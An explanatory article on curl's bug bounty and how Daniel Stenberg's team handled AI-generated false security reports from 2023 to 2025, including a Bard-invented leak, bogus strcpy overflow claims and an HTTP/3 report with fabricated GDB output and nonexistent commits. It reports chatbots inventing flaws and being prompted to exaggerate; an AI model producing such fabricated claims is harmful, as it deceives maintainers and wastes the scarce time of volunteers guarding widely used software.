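# Daniel Stenberg and AI-generated bug reports to curl, 2023 to January 2026

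## curl, its bug bounty and how a security report is checked

curl is a free, open-source program for transferring data to and from internet servers. It comes in two forms: a command-line tool, which programmers type into a terminal or build into scripts, and libcurl, a library of code that other software calls when it needs to fetch or send something. Daniel Stenberg, a Swedish developer, founded the project, which dates its first release to 1996, and he has worked on it full time since 2019. No company owns it. By early 2026 the code had grown to about 180,000 lines and the project credited more than 3,500 people with contributions, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk by Stenberg for the Linux news site LWN.

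Most people who use curl never see it, because its library, libcurl, is built into other products. These include phone operating systems, car entertainment systems, televisions, home routers and printers, as well as the YouTube app, Spotify, Instagram and Fortnite. The project's handbook gives a figure of more than twenty billion installations in *Users of curl*, and Stenberg wrote of perhaps thirty billion in *The pressure* (2026). Both figures are guesses, because anyone may redistribute curl without telling its developers, who learn of new users from licence notices and chance remarks. Even if the guesses are too high by half, a serious flaw in curl would affect equipment that nearly everyone owns.

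### Vulnerabilities, ordinary bugs and CVEs

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use to cause harm. Any other mistake in a program is an ordinary bug. The curl developers write in C, which requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and many vulnerabilities in C programs come from mistakes in doing so. Examples include a buffer overflow, where the program writes past the end of the space it set aside for some data, and a use-after-free, where it keeps using memory it has already released.

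Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) explains a real case of the second kind. When curl uploaded a file to a malicious server, the server could pause the upload and then cancel it. curl released the memory that held its record of the transfer but kept one pointer to that memory. During the clean-up, data from the server could be written there, and curl would then follow an address the attacker supplied and run the attacker's code. The attack needed an upload of roughly 135 kilobytes, a particular pattern of memory use and some knowledge of the victim's machine. Stenberg thought a crash was more likely.

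Whether a real flaw counts as a vulnerability depends partly on curl's vulnerability disclosure policy. Under the policy as it stood in April 2025, a crash that a malicious server can provoke is usually just a bug, because such a server can already do comparable damage by stalling or by sending enormous amounts of data. Small memory leaks and flaws in experimental features do not count, and problems caused by an application using libcurl in a way the documentation warns against probably do not either. Tricking someone into typing a hostile curl command is also excluded, since the same victim could be talked into typing a command that wipes the disk.

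Each confirmed vulnerability receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, a public identifier that anyone who ships or runs curl can use to look up the flaw and the versions it affects. The curl project assigns these numbers itself, but the CVE system has an appeals process, and Stenberg wrote that somebody else would issue a number if curl refused one to a real flaw.

### The bounty and who paid for it

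A bug bounty is a standing offer of money to outsiders who report vulnerabilities. Projects that pay are more likely to attract skilled researchers, who can choose where to spend their time. curl had already tried several bounties, but none lasted. Stenberg (2019) announced a new one in *the curl hackerone bug bounty* on 22 April 2019, with rewards of up to 2,000 USD. Reports went through HackerOne, a commercial platform that hosts bounty programmes.

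The curl bug bounty received nineteen reports in its first month, Stenberg wrote in *Report from the curl bounty program* (2019). Two described real vulnerabilities, both of low severity, and earned their finders 150 and 200 USD. Many of the others came from people who seemed to run the same standard scripts on every project that appeared on HackerOne. Some complained, for instance, that anyone could edit curl's wiki, which Stenberg considered normal for a wiki.

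At first the project paid these rewards itself, out of donations. It had paid almost 17,000 USD by September 2021, when the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund linked to HackerOne and financed by large companies, took over the payments, according to *curl joins the reborn IBB bug-bounty program* (2021). Stenberg was sceptical at first because an earlier version of the fund had paid for only two or three curl flaws. He was persuaded partly because curl's own security team would remain the sole judge of what counted as a vulnerability, and the fund would be involved mostly at the end, to settle the reward.

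The sums then rose. Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* reported that by autumn 2024 a low-severity flaw earned about 500 USD, a medium one 2,500 and a high one almost 5,000. curl itself received 20 percent of the fund's money for each bounty. The programme paid out more than three times as much in the two and a quarter years after the change as in the two and a half years before it. A good part of the money went to skilled researchers such as Harry Sintonen, who had collected 29,620 USD for 25 reports, but anyone with a HackerOne account could try to earn a bounty.

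HackerOne's main defence against careless senders was a reputation score. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, an account starts with 100 points and gains seven for each report that the project accepts as valid, plus more if the report earns a bounty. The account loses five points for a report closed as "not applicable" and ten for spam, while a report closed as "informative" leaves the score unchanged. Accounts with a high score receive invitations to private programmes, and a falling score limits how many reports an account can send in a given period. Under HackerOne's *Report States*, "not applicable" means that the report contains no valid, reproducible issue. "Informative" means that the report contains valid information but requires no action, though curl used this label mostly for ordinary bugs.

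The penalty matters to researchers who have a reputation to protect, but a newcomer who sends one worthless report only drops from 100 to 95 and would need to send twenty to reach zero. Stenberg called the system a "mild deterrence" and noted that, as a side effect, some senders argued with the team to have their reports closed as informative instead.

### One report, from submission to CVE

Triage means reading a report, testing its claim and deciding whether the report describes a vulnerability, an ordinary bug or neither. In *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, Stenberg (2025) described how curl did this in September 2025, when it received three or four reports a week.

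The sender submitted the report on HackerOne, where only the sender and curl's security team could read it. This secrecy was meant to keep attackers from learning about a real flaw before a fix existed. The team had seven members, all experienced curl maintainers, and on average one of them answered within the first hour. This first answer confirmed that a human had seen the report but did not say whether it was valid.

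Several members then examined the claim. They read the code, checked it against the documentation and the rules of the relevant network protocol, and ran any script the sender had supplied to reproduce the flaw. If the claim might have merit, they asked the sender follow-up questions. This took between a few hours and several days. The team dismissed and closed most reports. When the problem was real but harmless, the discussion moved to curl's public bug tracker. A small fraction of reports proved to be vulnerabilities, which the team typically confirmed 36 hours after submission, according to figures from autumn 2024.

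The team then gave each confirmed vulnerability one of four severity ratings, from "low", for flaws that are very hard or unlikely to trigger, to "critical", for flaws that let a remote attacker easily take over a system running curl in a common configuration. Senders usually rated their findings several degrees higher than the team did, and the two sides sometimes argued at length before agreeing. The team rated three of the first 73 confirmed vulnerabilities "high" and none "critical".

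The team and the person who reported the flaw worked out a patch together, partly to check that they had understood the problem. The team added fixes for flaws rated low or medium to curl's public code straight away, so that they would get some testing before the next release, but did not mention security. It held back fixes for more serious flaws until about 48 hours before the release. Releases normally came every eight weeks, but the team could bring one forward. After receiving the report of the upload flaw described above on 15 September 2026, it confirmed the report within hours and cut the cycle to six weeks.

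Meanwhile the team reserved a CVE number and wrote an advisory, a public notice giving the cause of the flaw, its possible effects, the affected versions and the code changes that introduced and fixed it. About a week before the release, the team warned the makers of open-source operating systems. On release day it published the CVE and opened the HackerOne discussion to the public. The sender could then claim the reward from the Internet Bug Bounty.

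By 2025 the team was also publishing the reports it had rejected, along with the conversations that followed, so outsiders can read many of the false reports themselves instead of relying on Stenberg's descriptions.

No part of this process was automated, so a person had to read every submission. Because the project prioritizes security work over almost everything else, a false report took developers away from fixing bugs and writing features until they had refuted it.

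### The count of January 2024

In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, published in January 2024, Stenberg wrote that curl had received 415 reports since April 2019 and that the programme had paid over 70,000 USD in rewards. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.)

| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed vulnerability | 64 | 15.4% |
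| Informative, typically an ordinary bug | 77 | 18.6% |
| Neither | 274 | 66.0% |

The first line gives the confirmed rate, the share of submitted reports that turn out to be real vulnerabilities, which was about one in six or seven. Two of every three reports were worthless to the project. AI can have contributed little to this, since the period ends just as the first AI-written reports were coming in. The invalid share was similar across HackerOne as a whole, where estimates run from 50 to 70 percent.

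Stenberg did not consider this much of a problem at the time. The senders were mostly what he called "luck seekers", who searched the source code for suspicious-looking patterns or ran a basic security scanner, then forwarded the results without adding any analysis. He compared their reports to the most stupid kind of spam email. Later that year, he added that a surprising number complained of "information exposure" on curl's website, where everything was already public. The team could usually dismiss such reports in a few minutes.

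The share of reports that described real vulnerabilities stayed about the same for most of 2024. Between the January count and the one in *curl bug-bounty stats* that autumn, curl received another 62 reports, of which nine (14.5 percent) were vulnerabilities. With so few reports, the difference from the earlier rate is not meaningful.

The confirmed rate doesn't measure how long the false reports take to refute, and Stenberg's complaint from the beginning was about time. The team can dismiss an obviously bad report in minutes, but it has to examine a long, well-written and technically plausible one in the same way as a real one. It learns that such a report is false only at the end of that examination.

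### What Stenberg meant by "AI slop"

In January 2024 Stenberg wrote of "crap" and "rubbish". He later used "AI slop" for reports that people produced with AI and sent without checking, and whose claims are false or empty. The abstract of his August 2025 talk, *AI slop attacks on the curl project*, describes people who ask a chatbot to find security problems in an open-source project, get something that "sounds right", and send it in. For a talk in early 2026, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, he described the result as "quickly produced almost-real-looking rubbish" and blamed "sloppy humans" for it.

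A report that an AI wrote and a competent person verified is not slop in this sense. From the start, Stenberg did not object to people using AI to translate their findings or tidy their English, and he expected AI tools that could find real flaws to appear.

The team also labelled and counted slop reports. In *Updated bug bounty stats, six years in*, Stenberg reported a total of 520 submissions, 11 of them marked "AI slop". He also kept a public list, *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*, which had 36 entries by November 2025. Nine have titles that refer to an alleged buffer overflow. The list leaves out several other reports that he described as highly suspicious.

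That remark points to a difficulty with every count of slop. Whoever applies the label must judge how a text was produced, and senders have good reason to hide that. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), Stenberg also wrote of "human slop", meaning equally worthless reports that the team could not immediately identify as AI-generated, though it often suspected they were. A rise in labelled slop could therefore come from more AI use, or from the team getting better at spotting it or quicker to suspect it. The confirmed rate is the steadier measure because it depends on whether the reported flaw was real, regardless of how the report was written.

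## The first AI-written reports and the January 2024 blog post

Stenberg first complained publicly about an AI-written report in October 2023. He discussed it again, along with a second report from late December, in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*, a blog post he published on 2 January 2024. Both reports were false. The team dismissed the October one quickly, but the December one stayed open from morning until afternoon, and Stenberg read the same code three times before asking his first question. Much of the post is about why the December report took longer to dismiss.

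### October 2023: a leak that Bard made up

In early October 2023 the curl team was preparing to publish CVE-2023-38545, a vulnerability it had rated "high". Stenberg had told users that it was the worst flaw in curl for a long time, but kept the details secret. In his weekly email to subscribers, *[Daniel's week] October 13, 2023*, he wrote that companies kept asking for an early look.

On 10 October, the day before publication, a HackerOne user warned the team that details of the vulnerability were already public. The user, shelldoit (2023), in *[Critical] Curl CVE-2023-38545 vulnerability code changes are disclosed on the internet*, had asked Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, about the flaw. Bard had supplied a description of it, the corrected code, the ID of the code change and the name of the programmer who made the change. The user claimed to have easily built a working attack from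 this information and told the team to remove it from the internet.

Bard's answer described an integer overflow in `curl_easy_setopt()`, the function that applications call to set libcurl's options. An integer overflow occurs when a number becomes too large for the space reserved for it. The supposed fix rejected any timeout that was negative or above the maximum its variable could hold. The second condition could never reject a timeout, because no variable can hold a number above its maximum.

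curl's advisory, *CVE-2023-38545*, describes the real flaw as a buffer overflow in the code for SOCKS5 proxies, which are servers that pass on traffic for someone else. Stenberg had written the faulty code himself, and he explained the mistake in *How I made a heap overflow in curl* (2023). curl can either look up a website's address itself or send the site's name to the proxy to look up. When the name was too long to send, curl was supposed to do the lookup itself. But if the proxy responded slowly, curl paused, and when it resumed, it no longer followed that rule and copied the overlong name into a block of memory that could be too small for it.

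Nothing in the sender's text matched this. Stenberg called the report a hallucination, the usual word for false statements that a language model presents as fact, and wrote that it combined details of older curl flaws with invented ones. In *[Daniel's week] October 20, 2023* he told subscribers that the report contained "exactly no truth". He exaggerated slightly, since the report correctly named 8.4.0 as the version with the fix, but he was right about the flaw, the code and their alleged leak through Bard. The team closed the report as not applicable. Stenberg added that, luckily, it was so bad that nobody had wasted much time on it.

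A real leak did happen late that evening, about ten hours before the planned publication, when a vendor that had received the details in confidence put the patch into its public code repository. Jacek Migacz (2023), writing from an address at the software company Red Hat, apologised two days later in *Apology for Breaking CVE-2023-38545 Embargo*. The curl team discussed bringing the release forward but decided against it, because a rushed release could contain mistakes and many users had planned around the announced hour. In his January post, Stenberg said that the changes had not been disclosed, and he did not mention this leak. If the Bard report arrived after the leak, its title happened to be true, although the code in it was still not the real patch.

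So the team couldn't reject a warning like this just because it sounded unlikely. But this sender had named Bard in the opening lines, which made the report easy to dismiss. When Stenberg shared it on the social network Mastodon, a reader called Ingvar asked him to imagine the same report without that admission.

### December 2023: the WebSocket report

On the morning of 28 December, hackers_ (2024) claimed in the second report, *Buffer Overflow Vulnerability in WebSocket Handling*, that an attacker could run code on a victim's machine through curl's support for WebSocket, a protocol that lets two computers keep a connection open and send each other messages at any time. In a buffer overflow, data that does not fit in the buffer overwrites the memory next to it, and an attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program. The severity score was 8.6 out of 10.

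The report pointed to a real line in curl's source code that called `strcpy`, a standard C function that copies text from one place in memory to another. The function keeps copying until it reaches the end of the text and doesn't check whether the destination has enough room, so the programmer has to check separately. A search of C code for dangerous-looking patterns will find `strcpy`, but the call is only dangerous if the text can be too long for the destination.

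The call to `strcpy` could not overflow the buffer. To open a WebSocket connection, curl sends the server a key made of 16 random bytes encoded as text. The encoded key is always 24 characters long and takes up 25 bytes with its end marker, while the buffer had room for 40. A copy of the function in the source code of Fuchsia, a Google operating system that includes curl, checks the key's length directly before calling `strcpy`. If the key were too long, curl would return an error before copying anything.

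The sender gave three steps for reproducing the problem. The first was to start a WebSocket connection with a "crafted request". The second was to provide a key longer than the buffer, which is impossible because curl generates the key itself, without input from the user or the server. The third was to "observe" that the code used `strcpy` without a proper check. This step should have described a crash or some other effect of running the program, but it made a false claim about the source code instead. The sender supplied no script and no evidence of having run anything.

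Stenberg thought the report looked better than the average first report. It was neatly organised, written in proper English, and included a proposed fix that replaced `strcpy` with `strncpy`, a related function that copies only up to a given number of characters. He had not come across the sender before, but the account had a decent reputation score on HackerOne and had filed reports elsewhere. He was fairly relaxed about the report only because curl's WebSocket code was still experimental and the bounty did not cover it, so even a correct report could not have earned the sender money.

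Stenberg sent his standard reply to confirm that the report had arrived. Nineteen minutes later, he had read the code three times without finding the overflow, and he asked the sender exactly where and how it would happen. The answers did not help. One, which a reader of the post later quoted, began, "Certainly! Let me elaborate on the concerns raised by the triager". The triager was Stenberg, the person the sender was replying to. Most likely, the sender was pasting Stenberg's questions into a chatbot and pasting its answers back. Another reader noticed that the sender kept addressing a different user, and could hardly write a coherent sentence when asked why.

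Stenberg repeated his questions, received more invented details and closed the report as not applicable that afternoon. He wrote that he did not know for sure that a language model had produced the replies, but that they had several signs of it. *This Week in Security* (2024), a weekly column on Hackaday, a site for hardware and software enthusiasts, also rejected the reported bug, finding "pretty robust length checks" in the code.

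curl kept receiving false reports about its harmless `strcpy` calls for another two years. In December 2025 the project banned the function from its code, as Stenberg explained in *no strcpy either* (2025). His main reason was that over decades of editing, a length check and the copy it protects can become separated in the code, and one can then be changed without the other. The replacement takes the sizes of the text and the buffer, and does the check and the copy together. The developers had already removed `strncpy`, which the sender of December 2023 had recommended, because it can leave text without an end marker and because cutting text short is rarely right. Stenberg mentioned fewer AI-written complaints about `strcpy` as a small extra benefit, but he expected no net gain because chatbots would generate complaints about something else.

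### Why a better false report costs more

Stenberg's main argument in the January post is that more convincing false reports do more damage. He had been able to discard most earlier bad reports quickly because they looked bad.

Maintainers used to be able to judge a bug report partly by how well it was written, because someone who could describe a flaw in detail, point to the line and propose a patch had usually understood the code. Stenberg read the December report this way, writing that the sender appeared to understand the issue well enough to come up with a solution. A chatbot can produce the description and the patch without anyone understanding the code. Hackaday described the result as an "illusion of competence" that takes a maintainer longer to see through.

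Such a report also takes much more work to reject than to send. The sender only has to name a line of code and say that it is dangerous. The maintainer has to find out where the data comes from, how long it can be and what checks it passes on the way. If he asks a question and receives a new invented detail, he has to check that too. A person who made an honest mistake will normally recognise it at this point and withdraw the report, but someone who forwards the questions to a chatbot can continue for as long as the maintainer keeps answering.

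Stenberg compared this to spam, where the cost also falls on the people who receive it, and added that dealing with rubbish is draining.

The two reports fit this argument well, but they give little indication of how large the problem was. Stenberg did not say how many hours the December report took, and part of the time between morning and afternoon must have been spent waiting for replies. His counts suggest the numbers were still small. HackerOne had delivered 401 reports to curl by 20 October 2023 and 415 by 2 January 2024, which is fourteen in over ten weeks, or between one and two a week. Even if a chatbot had written half of them, a team of volunteers and one full-time developer could have handled them. In January 2024 the argument was mainly a warning about what would happen if such reports became common.

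### The problem of recognising AI text

Hackaday suggested that the long-term solution might be "simply" to detect reports that read as if a chatbot wrote them and mark them as spam. The quotation marks around "simply" are Hackaday's.

Stenberg did not think that signs of AI in the wording were enough to show that a report was false. Many people who report flaws in curl are not fluent in English. If they use a chatbot to translate or phrase their findings, their reports can contain the same stock phrases as the false ones and still describe a real flaw. He was also used to reports that became clear only after a few questions, so confusing early answers didn't prove much either.

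Rejecting a real report because of its style could leave a vulnerability open in billions of devices, which is far worse than losing an afternoon to a false one. Curl was still receiving real reports. The day after the WebSocket report, one arrived that seemed accurate, and Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 29, 2023* that it would probably end up as a low-severity vulnerability. Kurt Seifried, who had earlier worked at Red Hat, had raised the same concern about testing senders' skill in a reply to Stenberg's October Mastodon post. He wrote that an unlikely person occasionally reports something valuable, and that security teams consider the risk of missing it unacceptable.

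Filtering by style would also miss many false reports. Stenberg noted that senders mix the chatbot's text with their own, so the result is not exactly what the AI wrote. The giveaway phrases are only one chatbot's default style, and a sender can ask for a different one. One reader of the post said he had no doubt that ChatGPT had written the "Certainly!" reply, but admitted that the post had prepared him to look for it. Stenberg was not prepared in this way when he opened the report on 28 December, and the text did not strike him as wrong.

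That left the team to check whether the claim was true, which was slow. Stenberg suspected that as AI-written reports became more common, maintainers would get better at recognising AI text and start dismissing reports that contained it. He called this unfortunate for people who used AI tools only for translation or wording.

### Bans, deposits and predictions

Stenberg also complained in the original post that HackerOne had no function for banning senders of such reports from a project. He said that he would have used one and that he had asked the company for better support. Closing a report as not applicable lowered the sender's score, but he considered this "a very small nudge" when it happened only once in a single project. He later added a note to the post saying that the function already existed and he had not looked in the right place.

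Stenberg could ban users, as he had wanted from the start, but in a 2026 talk that LWN covered, he said that banning does not work well when a user can create a new account the next day.

Several readers proposed that senders pay a small deposit or donation with each report. Others objected that some honest researchers could not pay and that curl had always tried to make contributing easy.

Within days, the technology sites LWN, The Register, Slashdot and The Stack and the discussion forum Hacker News had mentioned the post, according to *[Daniel's week] January 6, 2024*. Much of the interest was in the bogus reports, but Stenberg did not call using AI to find security problems a bad idea in general. He wrote that although he had yet to see a good example of it, he was convinced that tools would appear that could do it at least part of the time.

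He also suspected that even a tiny human check would greatly improve the results of any such tool, and would continue to do so for a long time. The WebSocket report supports him, because anyone who could read C could have found the length check by looking just above the `strcpy` call. Stenberg was right about the tools as well, though AI-assisted researchers did not send curl a large number of real bugs until autumn 2025. The software developer Simon Willison then recalled the remark about the human check when he wrote about their results.

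Stenberg also predicted that curl would receive more rubbish reports. Language models were easy to use and widely available, the bounty offered quick money, and he was sure people would keep looking for shortcuts to it.

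## December 2024: curl asks reporters to say whether they used AI

By December 2024 curl was regularly receiving the rubbish reports Stenberg had predicted, though still in small numbers. In the second week of that month he spent part of his Sunday on one of them and changed the bounty's rules because of it. The project then released a new version of curl and announced a real vulnerability, the oldest it had ever fixed. On Friday someone sent AI-written reports to at least twelve projects, including curl, and left part of a ChatGPT conversation in some of the reports. Stenberg (2024) described the week in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2024*.

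### The report about `Curl_inet_ntop`

The Sunday report was number 2887487 on HackerOne, *Buffer Overflow Risk in Curl_inet_ntop and inet_ntop4* (napol-webug, 2024). The sender began by calling curl "a software that I love" and apologising in case the report was wrong. A long analysis followed, with more than fifteen headings, two test programs, a proposed fix and a severity rating of "high".

`Curl_inet_ntop` converts an internet address from binary into readable text, such as 192.168.0.1. The calling code supplies a buffer for the text and the buffer's size. For IPv4 addresses, the older and shorter kind, a second function, `inet_ntop4`, does the conversion. It writes the text into a temporary buffer, then copies it to the caller's buffer with `strcpy`, the main function discussed in the WebSocket report a year earlier. napol-webug claimed that neither function checked whether the caller's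 buffer was large enough, and that an attacker might therefore be able to take over a system.

In curl's source file, *inet_ntop.c* by Vixie and Vanem, `inet_ntop4` does measure the text just before copying it, and it returns an error if the text will not fit. That version of the file dates from 2025, but *inet ntop*, a copy from the much older curl 7.55.0, contains the same check. Many users do not run this code, because curl includes it only on systems that lack their own version of the function.

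napol-webug was right about one detail. The function also contains a debugging check that the buffer holds at least 16 bytes, and the builds that ordinary users run leave it out. But the length check a few lines further down remains in every build. Even without it, the overflow would have consisted of a few digits and dots, which gives an attacker very little to work with.

The mistake is visible without curl's source code because napol-webug copied the length check into the first test program. That program tries to put 192.168.0.1, which takes up 12 bytes with its end marker, into a 10-byte buffer. napol-webug said this would overflow the buffer and might crash the program, but the check stops the copy and the program prints an error message. napol-webug also gave instructions for running this test with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors, and said it would find the overflow,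 but there was none to find. The second program calls `inet_ntop4` but doesn't define it, so it can't be built as written. The proposed fix for `inet_ntop4` kept the check and replaced `strcpy` with `strncpy`, as the sender of the WebSocket report had suggested.

Stenberg was polite at first. He thanked the sender and asked about the submission, but the sender then contradicted themselves, according to *To the point of burnout* from the German technology site heise online. Another curl developer also tried to help, according to It's FOSS's *Curl is Done With AI Slop*, but when Stenberg asked a follow-up question, the sender replied with another long block of AI-written text. Stenberg told the sender that curl kept receiving such slop and that it added to the maintainers' workload. He then closed the report and marked it as spam.

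The sender complained about this. Stenberg admitted that the team had ended the conversation "swiftly and abruptly", but did not regret it. A republished copy of the report lists its status as "not applicable" instead of spam, so someone may have changed the label later, which would have halved the sender's penalty.

Stenberg had not been sure that a language model was answering him about the WebSocket report, but this time he made the accusation directly. He had become quicker to dismiss text that looked AI-generated, as he had predicted maintainers would, although he still asked about the claim first. This report is sixth on the public list he keeps under his username, bagder, and the two entries before it are also about `strcpy`.

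### Twelve GitHub reports and a pasted conversation

On the morning of Friday 13 December, a user filed at least twelve bug reports about widely used projects on GitHub, the site where curl and many other open-source projects keep their code and public bug trackers. Stenberg could tell that the user had made the reports with ChatGPT because some still contained the conversation.

The user had given ChatGPT some code and asked, "what is the major bug in this code". ChatGPT gave an answer that Stenberg called plausible but "patently false". The user then typed, "Write a GitHub bug report for that issue, make it sound extremely major", and submitted the result.

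Stenberg had to infer from the style and odd replies that a chatbot was involved in the WebSocket report and napol-webug's, but here he could read the user's prompts. The first assumed that the code had a major bug, which can lead a chatbot to invent one. The second asked for exaggeration before anyone had tested the claim. In the exchange as Stenberg reproduced it, the user never asked whether the bug was real or how to trigger it. The prompts show how easily someone can produce a long, alarming report without knowing anything about the program, though they don't show how other senders worked.

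curl's bounty does not explain this case, because the user filed the report in the public bug tracker, which was the wrong way to ask for money. Stenberg did not say what the user hoped to gain.

GitHub removed the account and all of its reports within four hours. Stenberg kept a screenshot of the curl report "for educational and entertaining purposes". The removal helped the maintainers of all the affected projects at once, whereas curl's team could only close reports and ban users in its own programme. Public reporting also helped, because anyone could see that one account had filed all the reports. HackerOne reports are confidential, so a maintainer who receives a dubious one cannot easily tell whether other projects have received one too.

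### The disclosure rule

Stenberg had already changed the bounty's rules in response to the Sunday report. He added to the programme's description on HackerOne that reporters must say whether they had used AI to generate their report. The project strongly recommended against using AI but did not forbid it.

Stenberg wrote that he was "pretty sure that won't have any effect". Someone who forwards a chatbot's answer without checking it probably hasn't read the programme's description either. Reporters who have read it have a reason to hide their AI use, because admitting it makes the team suspicious of a report that might earn them money. The team could rarely prove that a sender was lying unless the sender had pasted in the chatbot conversation.

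Stenberg still saw a small use for the rule because it gave the team "text to point to and a URL to paste into replies". A maintainer who objected to hidden AI use, which the programme's rules had not mentioned before, could now link to the rule and end the discussion. This could save some arguing with people like napol-webug, but the maintainer still had to read the report and work out whether the flaw was real. The rule also gave honest reporters a place to explain that they had used a chatbot for their English, which could keep the team from mistaking a translated report for an invented one. It is not known how many did so.

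A new slop report arrived on 18 December. Its sender had a HackerOne reputation score of about 1,000, far above that of most people who reported flaws to curl, as Stenberg (2024) wrote in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2024*. An account needs almost 130 valid reports to reach that score, or fewer if some earned bounties, so its owner should be an experienced researcher. Some people looked into the account's history, and Stenberg concluded that AI slop could now help "lazy incompetent researchers trick the system". If so, other projects had been accepting reports they should have rejected, and curl could no longer infer much about a reporter from a high score.

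To keep count, Stenberg then added an "AI slop" checkbox, visible to the team, to curl's HackerOne reports and ticked it for every obvious earlier case he could find. He found seven, all from roughly the past year, in a programme that received about two reports a week. He estimated that about 7 percent of reports, or one in fifteen, were slop, and thought that real vulnerabilities were arriving at about the same rate. His figures from that autumn, nine vulnerabilities in 62 reports, suggest that real vulnerabilities were about twice as common as slop.

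Stenberg's count of AI reports on HackerOne at the time was seven a year, or one every seven or eight weeks. It's FOSS wrote that he had complained to napol-webug of slop arriving "in huge numbers", but his count does not support that description. The true number was probably higher, since he ticked the box only when the AI use was obvious, but the problem was still mostly wasted hours and irritation. In *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2024* he named a "slop of the week", a report that described one of curl's own published vulnerabilities in new words.

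The team still could not ignore reports. The 500th report to reach curl through HackerOne arrived around New Year and described a real flaw, which the team rated low severity, according to *[Daniel's week] January 3, 2025*.

In May 2025 Stenberg moved the rule from the programme's description to the submission form, where every reporter had to say whether they had used AI (Willison, 2025). By April 2026 the question mattered much less. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that almost every security report now involved AI, that reporters rarely named the tool and that "we don't care", because most of the reports had become very good.

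### Seth Larson and the Python projects

curl was not the only project with this problem in December 2024. Seth Larson works on security for the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit organisation behind the Python programming language. He helps to triage reports for CPython, the standard version of Python, for the package installer pip, and for urllib3 and Requests, two libraries that do for Python programs much of what libcurl does for others. On 3 December, five days before napol-webug wrote to curl, Larson (2024), in *Slop security reports for open source*, warned of a "concerning trend" and named three possible causes: language models, faulty results from scanning tools, and reporters who did not think critically.

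Larson had noticed more reports that were "extremely low-quality, spammy, and LLM-hallucinated", as quoted in Security Boulevard's *AI Slop is Hurting Security* (2024). Like Stenberg, he found that they looked legitimate at first glance and took time to refute. ITPro's *AI 'slop security reports' are driving open source maintainers mad* quoted him as saying that the trend was hard to see because the reports were spread over thousands of projects. Security reports are also confidential, so maintainers felt discouraged from describing them to others or asking for help. Stenberg was unusual in publishing what he received.

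One of Larson's examples concerned SSLv2, an encryption protocol from the 1990s that is no longer safe to use. Someone had run a security tool on urllib3, found that the code mentioned SSLv2, and reported this as a vulnerability. But the code mentioned SSLv2 in order to disable it. Larson blamed people who run scanners and forward the output "seemingly without a moment of critical thinking", a remark quoted in *AI Slop Is Polluting Bug Bounty Platforms with Fake Vulnerability Reports* (Gooding, 2025), an article for the software security company Socket. The SSLv2 report could have been written without a language model. It resembles the ones that curl's "luck seekers" had been sending for years, which suggests that Larson was describing a habit that predated AI tools as well as the use of those tools.

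Larson told reporters not to use language models to look for vulnerabilities, because they "cannot understand code" or the intent behind it. He said a human should review every report before it is sent, and asked reporters to include patches and not to experiment on volunteers. Stenberg took a less absolute position and expected useful AI tools to come. Asking for patches made sense when writing one required understanding the code, but napol-webug's report also included a patch.

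Larson wanted the platforms that handle security reports to add CAPTCHA puzzles to stop automated submissions, limit how many reports a new account could send, and provide a way to publish an abusive report without creating a vulnerability record. He hoped that publishing the senders' names would shame some of them into stopping. He also wanted platforms to remove the public credit these senders received for their reports.

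Larson wrote that maintainers should treat low-quality reports as if they were malicious and put in as much effort as the sender had, "ie, near zero". He suggested replying briefly that the report looked AI-generated, incorrect or like spam, asking for more justification, and then closing the report. Closing it is important because Stenberg had asked both the WebSocket sender and napol-webug to explain themselves while their reports were still open, and each time he got more text to read. But a maintainer has to decide that a report is low-quality before sending Larson's reply, and with the more convincing reports that decision takes most of the time.

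In February 2026, Larson proposed a different kind of rule in *Respecting maintainer time should be in security policies* (Larson, 2026). A first report would have at most six sentences, with a short test script if needed. The sender would give no severity rating and let the maintainers decide whether the behaviour was a vulnerability. Larson pointed out that these rules did not have to mention AI, so nobody would need to argue about whether a report complied. curl's disclosure rule was open to such arguments because only the sender knew whether they had used AI.

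A chatbot can write a short report as easily as a long one, and maintainers still have to test the claim, though they have less to read first. Larson acknowledged that many researchers put everything into the first report to avoid a long exchange later, and he advised maintainers to be lenient with anyone who seemed to be acting in good faith.

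## May 2025: the HTTP/3 report and the claim that curl was "effectively being DDoSed"

On Sunday, 4 May 2025, during a weekend of talks in Prague, the curl developers received a false report about HTTP/3. It was the sixth report that year that the team labelled AI slop. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] May 9, 2025*, wrote that he "felt that enough is enough". Within two days he had published a LinkedIn post that announced a new question on the submission form and instant bans for slop, and compared the reports to an attack on the project. LinkedIn counted 512,000 views of the post.

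### A crash that never happened

HTTP/3 is the newest version of the protocol that clients such as browsers and curl use to fetch web pages. One connection carries many transfers at once, each in its own stream, so the client needs a way to tell the server which ones matter most. *HTTP/3 Stream Dependency Cycle Exploit* (evilginx, 2025) claimed that a malicious server could send curl contradictory priorities, in which stream 3 depended on stream 7 and stream 7 on stream 3. The function that handled them would supposedly call itself repeatedly and corrupt curl's memory, which would crash curl or perhaps let the attacker run code.

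evilginx presented this as a professional "penetration testing report" and supplied far more evidence than the sender of the WebSocket report had. It included a patch for aioquic, a Python library for building HTTP/3 servers, which added a function for sending the circular priorities. A short program then used the modified library to open dozens of streams to curl, fill them with the letter A and send the priorities. There was also a script to start the server and point curl at it.

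The most alarming part was the crash analysis, which showed output from GDB, a tool for pausing a program and inspecting its memory. In the output, curl had crashed in a function called `ngtcp2_http3_handle_priority_frame`, and one of the processor's registers, the small stores it works from, contained `0x4141414141414141`, the hexadecimal form of eight letter As. If the output had been real, it would have meant that data from the server had reached a place where it could influence what the processor did next.

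The function does not exist in curl, and the GDB session was fake, as Brockmeier reported from Stenberg's 2026 talk. In his slides for that talk, Stenberg added under the heading "LIES" that the crash does not happen and that the register contents were invented too.

Confirming that the function did not exist took work. Its name begins with ngtcp2, a separate library that curl can use for HTTP/3, so searching curl's own code was not enough. Sintonen, the researcher who had earned almost 30,000 USD from curl's bounty, said that when challenged about the missing code, evilginx referred to older or newer versions of the components and cited commit hashes (the IDs of individual code changes) that did not exist. Each answer gave the team another version to search.

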